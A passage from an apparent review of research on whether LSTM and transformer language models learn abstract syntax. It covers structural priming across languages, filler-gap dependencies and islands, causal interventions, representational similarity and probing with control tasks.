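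Greek provides the strictest control on shared words because it has its own alphabet and so shares almost no tokens with English. It also marks the passive with a verb ending, while English uses "is" and a participle. In the models whose training data included both languages in the second half of training, passives still primed passives between Greek and English, whichever of the two came first, so shared strings of letters can't explain the priming.

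Priming between English and Greek or Polish was less robust than between English and Dutch or Spanish, although all the models had the same amount of training text. When training switched entirely to the second language, the models largely forgot the first. Priming persisted after the switch for Dutch and Spanish but not for Greek. Arnett and colleagues suggest that shared tokens and similar grammar may both contribute to priming. Priming was also stronger when English was the target language, whichever language the model learned first, perhaps because English depends more on word order.

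A second language still doesn't remove every lexical cue. A bilingual model could learn similar vectors for Greek "από" and English "by" because they occur in similar surroundings, and "από" could then prime "by" much as "by" primes itself. Testing scrambled Greek primes before intact English targets would separate this lexical effect from an effect of structure. The same design would work for an LSTM trained on both languages, with its weights updated after each prime, and would avoid the comma that makes Frank's result ambiguous.

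## Whether constructions with a gap share a representation

Testing across languages keeps a structure while replacing its words. A similar test is possible within English, because several constructions contain a filler and a gap but look different on the surface. In the examples below, "(gap)" marks the empty position and is not part of the networks' input.

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know what Mary bought (gap) today |
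| Relative clause | The snacks that Mary bought (gap) were stale |
| Cleft | It is these snacks that Mary bought (gap) today |
| Topicalised sentence | These snacks, Mary bought (gap) today |
| "Tough" sentence | These snacks are tough to buy (gap) here |

No word marks the gap, and the filler can be a question word or an ordinary noun phrase. "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today" looks more like the cleft than the question does, but it has no filler or gap. A network that relied on particular words would therefore group these sentences differently from one that tracked gaps.

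Linguists disagree about how much constructions with a gap have in common. As Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin (2022) note in *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, some derive them all from one abstract mechanism, while others see a mixture of constructions with their own peculiarities. A network that learned each construction separately might therefore still represent English correctly. But a shared representation would be good evidence of abstract syntax, since the constructions share so few words.

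### The two-by-two test

Before asking whether constructions with a gap share a representation, researchers had to find out whether LSTMs connect a filler with a gap at all. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues designed the standard test in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* Each sentence has four versions, with or without a filler and with or without a gap, and only the versions with both or neither are grammatical.

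| | Object present | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know that the lion devoured (gap) at sunrise |
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know what the lion devoured (gap) at sunrise |

The measure is an interaction between the two factors:

I = [S(filler, object) − S(no filler, object)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

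S is the surprisal of the words after the object or gap (here, "at sunrise") or the total surprisal of the embedded clause. The first difference should be positive because "what" makes an object unexpected, and the second should be negative because "what" makes a gap expected.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "at sunrise" has a surprisal of 9 bits after "what" and 8 bits after "that" when the object is present, and 11 and 14 bits respectively when the object is missing. The interaction is then (9 − 8) − (11 − 14) = 4 bits. If "what" made all later words equally harder to predict, it would raise both differences by the same amount and cancel out, so a positive interaction means that the effect of the filler depends on the gap.

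Wilcox, Levy and colleagues tested Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM and Google's much larger one. Both had a clear positive interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A 5-gram count model had an interaction of exactly zero, so memory for short word sequences cannot explain the result. Lengthening the subject by up to 12 words did not consistently weaken the LSTMs' interaction, but it did shrink when the sentence already had another gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise". This suggests that the networks predict only one gap per filler.

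The interaction can be positive even when a model partly fails. In the invented example, surprisals of 8 and 8 with the object and 10 and 14 without it would also give 4 bits, although the filler has no effect when the object is present. Ozaki and colleagues therefore required both differences to have the right sign. They also measured surprisal at the unwanted object ("a gazelle") instead of after it. Both LSTMs passed this test for all three gap positions in embedded questions, so they had learned both that a gap needs a filler and that a filler needs a gap.

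This does not rule out a lexical explanation. A network could learn that "what" and "who" tend to come before a verb with a missing object, without learning that clefts follow the same pattern.

### Islands

Linguists call part of a sentence an island if it cannot contain a gap that belongs to a filler outside it. Islands often appear in arguments that children need innate knowledge of grammar, because nobody tells children which gaps are impossible. If a network has learned an island, the interaction between filler and gap should shrink or disappear inside it.

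| Island | Ungrammatical example | Google LSTM | Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause with "whether" | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured (gap) at the party | Smaller interaction | Smaller than in a clause without "that", but not reliably smaller than in one with "that" |
| Adjunct (a clause of time, cause or condition) | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed (gap) on the shelf | Smaller | Smaller |
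| Relative clause | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted (gap) last year | Smaller in three of four comparisons | Smaller in all four |
| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by (gap) fetched a high price at auction | No reliable change | Smaller, but also inside objects, where English allows the gap |

A smaller interaction might mean only that the network loses track of the filler in complicated sentences. The clause with "whether" offers the best test of this, because replacing "whether" with "that" gives an equally complex sentence without an island. The Google LSTM distinguished the two, but the difference for the smaller LSTM fell just short of significance. The smaller LSTM also treated every prepositional phrase as an island, which fits the complexity explanation better than a rule about subjects.

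*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) later extended the positive case by reporting that language models also learn the hierarchical conditions on gaps.

### Chaves's objections

Chaves (2020) argued in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* that the same two LSTMs had learned gaps "only very imperfectly" and had probably picked up surface regularities instead of the underlying mechanism. His evidence comes from details that the original test sentences did not cover.

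When a gap is in subject position, the verb agrees in number with the filler. In "which lawyers I think you said were upset", "were" is plural because "lawyers" is. Da Costa and Chaves tested two LSTMs on 20 such sentences with up to four levels of embedding, and neither consistently gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The networks could apparently predict a gap without keeping track of whether the phrase that fills it is singular or plural.

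Islands also have exceptions. People accept gaps in relative clauses that follow "there is" or "there were", as in "This was the problem which there were many mathematicians who worked on (gap)". The LSTMs' interaction was about 4 bits in simple sentences and about 1.5 in these, which are also longer and more complicated. The smaller interaction was still clearly positive, so it does not suggest that the networks missed the dependency altogether.

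For adjuncts, Chaves used ratings from 38 English speakers, who found some gaps much better than others. Gaps in "if" clauses were among the best, as in "What does Evan get grumpy if he is told to do?", and gaps in "because" clauses were among the worst. He then tested the LSTMs on the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated sentences. None of the interactions inside adjuncts differed reliably from zero, so the networks seemed to treat all adjuncts as islands. However, with five sentences per group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and one interaction in the better group came close to significance.

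The last test concerned negation. "How fast has she driven?" is a sensible question, but "How fast hasn't she driven?" is odd. In both LSTMs, the interaction was about as strong with "not" as without it. The oddness comes from the meaning, since "Which country haven't you visited yet?" is fine, so failing this test is weak evidence about syntax. Chaves himself argues that many islands depend partly on meaning and knowledge of the world, which makes them a poor test of whether a network has abstract syntax.

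His results show that the original claim about islands was too strong, but not that the networks rely on particular words, since none of the experiments identifies a surface cue that would produce the successes. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a later review of language models in general, also reports mixed results. Targeted studies mostly find sensitivity to islands, but models often miss the exceptions, and models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on "whether" and adjunct islands under stricter tests.

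### Common constructions first

If an LSTM used one representation for all gaps, we might expect it to handle the constructions about equally well. Ozaki and colleagues tested five constructions on the same two LSTMs, with 1,200 sentences for each set of materials. The networks did best on embedded questions, less well on clefts and comparatives ("more books than Alfred read"), worse on "tough" sentences and worst on topicalised sentences, where the interaction often had the wrong sign.

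The order roughly follows how common the constructions are. For Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, the correlation between the strength of the interaction and frequency in newspaper text was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the measure of surprisal. With frequency in a more varied collection of texts, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.52. Five constructions are too few for a firm conclusion. The pattern could arise because the networks learned each construction separately, or because they have one representation of gaps that rare constructions fail to trigger. To tell these apart, an experiment has to change one construction and measure the effect on another.

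### Priming one gap with another

Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used priming by adaptation to test whether constructions with a gap share a representation. Prasad and colleagues had found that different types of relative clause prime one another more than they prime coordinated sentences, although the difference was no larger than in untrained networks. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel compared a wider range of gaps, using five two-layer LSTMs with 400 units per layer. They tested eight constructions, with 15 priming and 25 test sentences for each. Six were islands, although some of their sentences were acceptable. The other two allow gaps, as in "Who is it probable that Bill likes?" and "How does she think that he died?".

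The main test mixed acceptable and unacceptable sentences. "What did Sam eat and broccoli?" is ungrammatical, but a network that reads from left to right has to expect a gap after "What did Sam", just as it would in a grammatical question. If the networks have a general representation of expecting a gap, sentences in each group should prime those in the other. The scrambled primes provide a lower baseline.

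| Priming sentences | Test sentences | Adaptation effect, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, scrambled | Acceptable | 0.64 |
| Acceptable, intact | Unacceptable | 1.32 |
| Unacceptable, scrambled | Unacceptable | 0.60 |
| Unacceptable, intact | Acceptable | 1.58 |

Intact primes had more than twice the effect of scrambled ones, even though the intact primes came from the other group. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel conclude that the LSTMs have a general representation for the existence of a filler-gap dependency. The baseline from scrambled primes was measured on different test sentences, but these should resemble the primes more closely, which probably makes the test stricter.

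### How much the sentences share

The published sentences allow another explanation. They cover eight constructions, but all are direct questions that open with a word such as "what", "who" or "how", with no clefts or topicalised sentences. Direct questions are presumably rare in the Wikipedia text on which the networks trained, so priming with 15 of them could make a network assign higher probability to an auxiliary verb near the start and a question mark at the end. Scrambling destroys both this pattern and the filler-gap dependency. Priming with questions that have no gap, such as "Does Alex like beans?", would separate the two.

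Unlike Prasad and colleagues' materials, these lists also reuse many words across sentences, including names, verbs and even unusual phrases such as "Fourier analysis" and "a Balkan language". Some pairs of sentences are nearly identical. One priming sentence is "Who did he hear that it is important to invite?", and a test sentence for the same construction only replaces "invite" with "see".

Repeated phrases affect the comparison between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, though near-duplicates within a construction don't. Six of the 15 priming sentences for adjunct islands contain "did he hear that", "did she say that" or "did they not like that", as do 12 of the 25 test sentences with acceptable gaps in object clauses. Scrambling breaks up these phrases, so the floor does not control for them. The extra 0.7 to 1 bit could come from gaps, the form of questions, repeated phrases or all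 three.

### Four constraints and the word "which"

The study also tested whether the LSTMs had learned four principles that linguists have proposed to explain why some gaps are possible and others are not.

- Subjacency holds that a filler moves to the front in steps, and that a word already occupying one of the stopping places blocks it.
- The Empty Category Principle requires that the surrounding structure make a gap identifiable as an empty position.
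- L-marking allows gaps inside phrases that a word such as a verb selects, which includes objects but not subjects or adjuncts.
- D-linking, short for discourse linking, makes some bad gaps more acceptable when the filler picks from a known set, as "which book" does and "what" does not.

If a network had learned a principle, sentences that obey it should prime each other more than they prime unrelated sentences with gaps or, where that comparison is possible, sentences that violate the principle.

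| Principle | Unrelated gap sentences | Same status (both obey or both violate) | Opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjacency | 1.51 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Empty Category Principle | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| L-marking | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.76 |
| D-linking | 1.64 | 1.80 | not tested |

Three of the four results go against the prediction. Sentences that violate subjacency primed one another less than unrelated sentences did. For the Empty Category Principle and L-marking, the strongest priming was between sentences of opposite status.

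Only D-linking appears to succeed, with an advantage of 0.16 bits. But D-linked questions begin with "which", so adapting to several of them could raise the probability of "which" and of a noun after it without affecting gaps. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel therefore checked whether D-linking helped the original LSTMs. People find "Which book did Will ask why John read?" better than "What did Will ask why John read?", but average surprisal in the networks was higher for the version with "which".

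This makes it unlikely that the priming reflects knowledge of D-linking. However, "which book" contains an extra noun that is hard to predict, which alone could raise the average surprisal of the whole sentence. Measuring surprisal only after the gap would be a fairer test.

Failing to find the principles in the LSTMs does not mean that the models lack abstract syntax, because the principles may be wrong. The materials also make the principles hard to detect, because the sentences listed as acceptable include "What did he hear that it is funny that a cup of coffee solves?", which few readers would accept without hesitation.

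### Training on one construction

In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues changed the training text instead. They trained Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM from scratch on its original Wikipedia text plus 864 clefts and matching sentences without a gap. They gave another LSTM 864 topicalised and matching sentences. If the network represents all gaps alike, extra training on one construction should improve its performance on the others.

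The table gives the interaction for sentences without islands, with the sign set so that a positive number means success.

| Construction in the test | Original LSTM | With added clefts | With added topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Cleft | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| "Tough" sentence | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Topicalised sentence, two versions | −0.9 to −1.1 | −0.5 to −0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

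Adding clefts to the training data did not teach the network topicalisation. Its sensitivity to islands improved in clefts and embedded questions but got worse in "tough" sentences. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the LSTM learns each construction separately and has no representation shared across them.

The experiment with clefts is a weak test of shared representation, because the network already handled simple clefts well. The interaction for clefts themselves rose by only 0.3, so there was little improvement to carry over to other constructions. The added sentences also made up only about 0.03 per cent of the training text.

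Topicalisation is a better test because the network had failed on it. Even training on topicalisation directly only partly worked. The LSTM learned that a gap is less surprising after a filler, but it still gave lower surprisal to the object in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese". The interaction also grew for embedded questions and shrank for clefts, which we would not expect if the constructions shared a single representation. But each condition has only one network, and it would take several to show whether these changes are more than chance.

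### Transplanting a gap inside a transformer

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for shared representations inside three Pythia transformers with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalised sentences.

Their method, distributed alignment search, starts from a pair such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs a word like "him". It learns one direction a, a vector of length 1, in the space of the model's internal vectors. The intervention then replaces the second sentence's value along that direction with the first sentence's value:

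h_new = h_base + a aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h_source comes from the sentence with the filler and h_base from the one without it. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the direction a until the change makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him". If a direction learned from questions also makes the model predict a gap in a cleft, the two constructions share something that the model uses.

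Directions learned from other constructions did transfer. In single-clause sentences, their effect at every position was larger than their effect on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, which covers a similar distance. The other used verbs with and without objects and had the same possible continuations, so a general preference for full stops could not explain the transfer.

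The sharing was far from complete. Transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (both "who" or both "what"), even within a single construction, although animacy should not affect the structure. It was also stronger between constructions with similar fillers. Transfer tended to run from common constructions to rarer ones, but relative clauses, the most common of all, transferred poorly. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also worked badly around the boundary between two clauses.

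### Architecture, scale or method

These transformers were trained on far more text than the LSTMs, but scale is probably not the whole explanation. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the same method to a small transformer trained on up to 100 million words, close to the 80 or 90 million used for the LSTMs. They scored each intervention by how far it shifted the log odds towards the other continuation. After 100 million words, interventions scored about 10 within a construction, 7.8 from topicalised sentences to questions, and 6.2 from questions to topicalised sentences. After 10 million words, the scores were only around 3. Partial sharing therefore doesn't require web-scale training, though these materials did not rule out an influence of punctuation.

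The method also has a weakness, because it learns its direction from examples and can fit their vocabulary. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) found that the method's directions failed on sentences with entirely new words. Activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on the other sentence and needs no training, gave consistent results with new words. In one Pythia model, the same three attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones, carried the filler's influence to the verb in all seven constructions. These results make the case for sharing in transformers stronger than it was with the 2025 method alone.

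Those heads also suggest how architecture could matter. A transformer can retrieve the filler directly when it reaches the verb, whereas an LSTM has to retain it through every word in between. This might make a transformer more likely to reuse one mechanism across constructions. But when Howitt and colleagues ran their sentences through an unmodified GPT-2, it succeeded and failed on largely the same constructions as the original LSTM, and this behaviour doesn't show how much of a representation the constructions share in either model.

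The difference in method seems the most likely explanation. Howitt and colleagues asked whether learning one construction helps a network learn another, while Boguraev and colleagues asked whether a fully trained model uses a common mechanism, and these questions can have different answers. Kumon and Yanaka followed their Pythia model through training and found that the mechanism reached nearly its full strength in embedded questions by step 4,000. At step 10,000, it was still below its final strength in pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is you", which are about 15 times rarer. The model learned the two constructions at different speeds but eventually used the same heads for both.

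An LSTM could do the same, and the priming between acceptable and unacceptable questions is consistent with that. But none of these studies copied a filler's representation from one construction to another inside an LSTM, so the positive evidence for LSTMs still comes from priming between sentences that are all questions and share many phrases.

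## Comparing and decoding hidden states

Priming measures only indirectly how similarly a network represents two sentences, through what the network learns from one and applies to the other. Researchers can also compare the hidden states directly or train a probe to predict a property from them. Lexical cues confound these methods too, because a hidden state contains a lot of information about the word the network has just processed.

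### Four kinds of sentence pair

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

*Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives four sentences that show what to compare: "Neural networks are interesting", "I study neural networks", "Maple syrup is delicious" and "John loves maple syrup". "Networks" and "syrup" each belong to the subject in one sentence and the object in another, which makes four kinds of pair. The table gives invented similarities for two imaginary LSTMs.

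| Structure | Words | Vectors compared | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "networks" as subject, with itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same | Different | "networks" as subject, "syrup" as subject | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different | Same | "networks" as subject, "networks" as object | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Different | Different | "networks" as subject, "syrup" as object | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Both networks have a value of 0.80 in the second row, but they differ in the third. In Network A, two uses of the same word are more alike than two subjects, so the word matters more than the structure. The reverse is true in Network B. A researcher who measured only the second row might wrongly conclude that both networks represent subjects in the same way.

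The last row shows the similarity between pairs that share neither the word nor the structure. In Network A, this is 0.75, which can happen if all the vectors share a large component unrelated to the sentence. Sharing a structure adds only 0.05, compared with 0.50 in Network B.

Even Network B might not represent subjects. The subject noun is the second word of its sentence and the object noun is the fourth, so a network that encoded only word position would produce the same pattern. A good set of sentences therefore also has to vary position separately from structure.

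### Learning to ignore the words in ELMo

Ravfogel and colleagues tested these comparisons on ELMo, a model built from LSTM language models that read each sentence in both directions. To get sentences with the same structure but different words, they took 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and made six variants of each. They replaced the content words one at a time with words that BERT, a transformer, predicted for that position. Each replacement had to belong to the same word class as the original, and most function words stayed the same. For example, one variant of "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" was "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

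They then trained a linear transformation f, which turns ELMo's vector of 2,048 numbers for a word into one of 75. Training works on pairs of words, each represented by the difference between its two transformed vectors. An anchor pair A comes from one sentence, a positive pair P from the same positions in one of its variants, and a negative pair N from an unrelated sentence. With d for 1 minus the cosine similarity, the loss is

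L = e^d(A,P) / (e^d(A,P) + e^d(A,N))

If the positive pair is 0.2 from the anchor and the negative pair is 0.8 from it, the loss is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 if the distances are equal. The negative pair was always the closest one from another sentence, so it often had similar words. ELMo's weights stayed fixed.

Ravfogel and colleagues took 400,000 content words from ordinary sentences and found each word's nearest neighbour before and after the transformation. The last column shows a control in which they trained the transformation on an ELMo with random weights.

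| Percentage of nearest neighbours that | ELMo | ELMo, transformed | Untrained ELMo, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the same word | 73.6 | 28.4 | 68.0 |
| Have the same grammatical function | 58.0 | 69.9 | 46.1 |
| Depend on a word with the same function | 47.3 | 60.3 | 43.0 |
| Have the same full path to the top of the syntax tree | 16.6 | 25.3 | 14.2 |

Before the transformation, almost three quarters of the neighbours were other uses of the same word. ELMo's vectors therefore resemble Network A's in reflecting words more than structure. These repeated words also explain some of the original agreement in grammatical function, since many words nearly always have the same function. For word classes that occur in many functions, agreement rose from 50.9 to 67.1 per cent after the transformation.

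The transformation can't have created this information by itself, because it did much worse on the untrained ELMo. A trained LSTM model therefore contains structural information that a linear map can separate from much of the information about particular words. The separation is incomplete, because more than a quarter of the neighbours were still the same word.

Function words are the main lexical cue that remains. They were the same in all the variants of a sentence, so the transformation could have learned to keep information about a nearby "of" or "by". Replacing these words as well, where the grammar allows it, would show how much of the improvement depends on them. The sentence sets also depend on BERT's word substitutions, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may swap verbs that look alike on the surface but require different structures.

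### Comparing similarities with syntax trees

The transformation has to be trained, so its success partly depends on the training. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) uses representational similarity analysis, which needs no training. Neuroscientists developed this method to compare patterns of brain activity. It measures the similarity of every pair of sentences twice, once with the network's vectors and once with the sentences' syntax trees, and then correlates the two sets of similarity scores. A high correlation means that sentences with similar trees tend to have similar vectors.

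To compare trees, Chrupała and Alishahi counted the fragments that two trees have in common, K(T₁, T₂), and corrected for the size of the trees:

K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √(K(T₁, T₁) K(T₂, T₂))

If two trees score 100 and 64 against themselves and 40 against each other, their similarity is 40/√(100 × 64), or 0.5. Every word was first replaced by the same placeholder, so shared words could not raise the score. The setting λ controls how much large fragments count. At λ = 1, they count in full and trees have to match closely to score high, while lower values favour small fragments.

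The LSTM in this study was InferSent, which reads in both directions. It was trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, so it isn't a language model. The table shows the correlations for 2,002 English sentences, with BERT for comparison. The bag of words represents a sentence only by how often each word occurs in it.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 |
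| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |

At λ = 0.5, word counts alone correlate with the trees, probably because long sentences and sentences with many function words have similar trees. More than half of the trained LSTM's correlation of 0.30 could come from such cues. In the stricter comparison, which removes them, only the trained models have a positive correlation. But a correlation of 0.10 accounts for just 1 per cent of the variation in tree similarity.

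Even that 1 per cent may not all be due to sentence structure. The untrained InferSent also had random word vectors, while the trained one used vectors that already reflected which words are alike. Sentences with similar trees contain similar word classes, so good word vectors could raise the correlation even if the LSTM encoded no sentence structure. An untrained LSTM with trained word vectors would be a better baseline.

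### Separating words and structure in transformers

Two studies from 2026, neither of which included an LSTM, try to split a vector into parts for the words and the structure. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a transformer with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences that have the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same sequence should cancel their different meanings and keep what they share.

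Call the average S and the vector of a new sentence with the same sequence X. Acevedo and colleagues removed from X only the part that points in the direction of S:

X_new = X − [(X · S) / |S|²] S

A linear probe could identify a sentence's word-class sequence from its hidden state 85 per cent of the time. Removing the average hidden state for that sequence reduced the probe's accuracy to 10 per cent, while removing the average for a different sequence reduced it only to 81 per cent. Removing a similar average for meaning, made from translations of the sentence into six languages, had no effect. Much of the information about the sequence therefore lies in a direction that sentences with different words share and that differs from the direction for meaning.

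The separation was uneven, since removing the average for meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with matching word classes, but removing the average for word classes made paraphrases less similar. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers.

The same sequence of word classes can have different structures. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon", where "with a spoon" belongs with the verb. "I liked the twist in the plot" has the same sequence, but "in the plot" belongs with the noun. The researchers checked examples and found that their sequences usually had only one structure, so the materials cannot show whether the model represents the structure or just the order of the classes.

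Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, extended the four-way comparison to many words at once. They chose words that occur in two classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and nouns that occur as both subject and object. For word i in class c, they averaged the vectors over different sentences and split the average M into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

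Here μ is the overall average, α is the part common to the word's uses in both classes, β is the part shared by all words in the class, and γ is the part specific to this word in this class. If a network represented "subject" fully abstractly, a noun's two uses would differ only in β, and γ would be zero.

In the last layer of six transformers, the component for the word (α) made up 83 to 90 per cent of the variation for subjects and objects, the component shared across words (β) 5 to 10 per cent, and the component specific to each word's use (γ) 5 to 9 per cent. Subjects therefore share a component, almost at right angles to the component for the words, but about as much of the difference between subject and object is specific to each noun. For nouns and verbs, γ was larger than β. Houghton and colleagues then removed the shared component and trained probes on what was left to distinguish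 a word's two uses. In the largest models, these probes were still right 80 to 84 per cent of the time for subjects and objects, and 90 to 94 per cent for nouns and verbs.

γ can be large even when the language has no exceptions. When small networks learned an artificial language with no word-specific effects, γ was reliably above zero in 45 per cent of runs with non-linear networks, against the 5 per cent expected by chance. LSTMs are also non-linear, so it is plausible that they mix shared and word-specific information too, but nobody in this line of work has measured this.

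### How a probe can succeed without syntax

Researchers train probes on sentences that people have labeled, for example with each word's class or grammatical function, and test them on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the label can be computed from the hidden state, but not that the network had already computed it.

Many words nearly always have the same label. A probe can usually identify the current word from a hidden state, so it can memorise a list of words and their labels. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that giving every word its most common word class was right 89.9 per cent of the time in newspaper text. Most of a probe's accuracy, even at 95 per cent, can therefore be achieved without context.

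Other surface properties can help a probe in the same way. Chrupała and Alishahi trained a simple probe to predict how deeply nested an arithmetic expression was, such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). When the probe used the states of an untrained LSTM, its predictions still correlated at 0.80 with the true depth. Deeper expressions tend to be longer, so the probe may have used information about length that even random weights preserve.

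### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the number of word classes in their data, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Run" might always be 10 and "dog" always 15. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

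selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic labels − accuracy on the random labels

They also tested probes that predict which word each word depends on in the syntax tree. In the random version, each word was always linked to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results below are for the first LSTM layer of ELMo.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
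|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Word class | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Word class | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links in the tree | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links in the tree | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear probe are almost equally accurate on word classes, but the non-linear probe learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. For links in the tree, it learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than English syntax. It could therefore have memorised words in the linguistic task, though this result doesn't prove that it did. This makes its 92.3 per cent accuracy on English links weak evidence that ELMo represents the tree.

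Selectivity can also reveal a difference between layers that accuracy barely shows. A linear probe for word classes scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained LSTM layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer and so must have used something that ELMo had learned.

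The same figures show a problem with the measure. On random labels, the same probe scored 75.7 per cent for the untrained layer and 65.2 for the trained one, so selectivity depends on how easily a probe can read the word from the vector as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random word-class labels and so appeared the least selective, although another test in the same paper had suggested otherwise.

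Random labels also control only for a probe's ability to memorize single words. A probe with low accuracy on random labels could still use neighbouring words or a common order of word classes to predict the real labels.

### Probing an untrained LSTM

As a control, Zhang and Bowman ran the same probe on LSTMs with random weights. They used supertags, 1,327 labels that specify how a word can combine with the words around it. A verb's supertag shows, for instance, whether the verb needs an object. Guessing the most common supertag for each word is right only 71.6 per cent of the time, so supertags depend much more on the sentence than word classes do.

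The table compares the accuracy of the best layer in the untrained LSTM, in a forward language model, which reads from left to right, and in a pair of language models that read in opposite directions. The language models were trained on 63 million sentences.

| Annotated sentences used to train the probe | Most common supertag for the word | Untrained LSTM | Forward language model | Both directions |
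|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 93.1 |
| 10 per cent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| 1 per cent | 62.3 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 83.9 |

With all the annotated sentences, the untrained LSTM did slightly better than the forward language model. The comparison favours the untrained LSTM, because it read in both directions and so had access to the words that follow. Still, its score of 85.4 per cent is 14 points higher than the list of words could achieve, and the network itself had no knowledge of English.

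Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An LSTM with random weights still keeps scrambled information about earlier words, and a probe with enough training examples can learn which combinations go with which supertags. To check, they trained probes to identify a word several positions away from the current one. The probes did better with the untrained LSTM than with any trained network. The trained language models gave the probe less information about exact neighbours but more help with syntax, at least when there were few training examples.

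With 1 per cent of the annotated sentences, a few hundred, the forward language model scored 14 points higher than the untrained LSTM. Some of this advantage came from its word vectors, which already group similar words. But the hidden states added almost 9 points to the 67.6 per cent that a probe scored on those vectors alone, compared with no more than about 3 points in the untrained network. This is good evidence that LSTM language models encode something about how words combine in a sentence. It does not show what they encode, because function words and the order of word classes would also help to predict a supertag.

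### Pseudowords in tree-reading probes

A whole syntax tree seems a better target than single labels. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B such that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for the two words. Linking the words that end up closest together then gives a predicted tree.

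Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, suspected that such probes benefit from meaning. A probe could learn that "dog" and "barks" often belong together, just as a network could in an agreement test. They therefore trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which they had replaced many content words with pseudowords that had the right endings, leaving the trees unchanged. They probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are all transformers.

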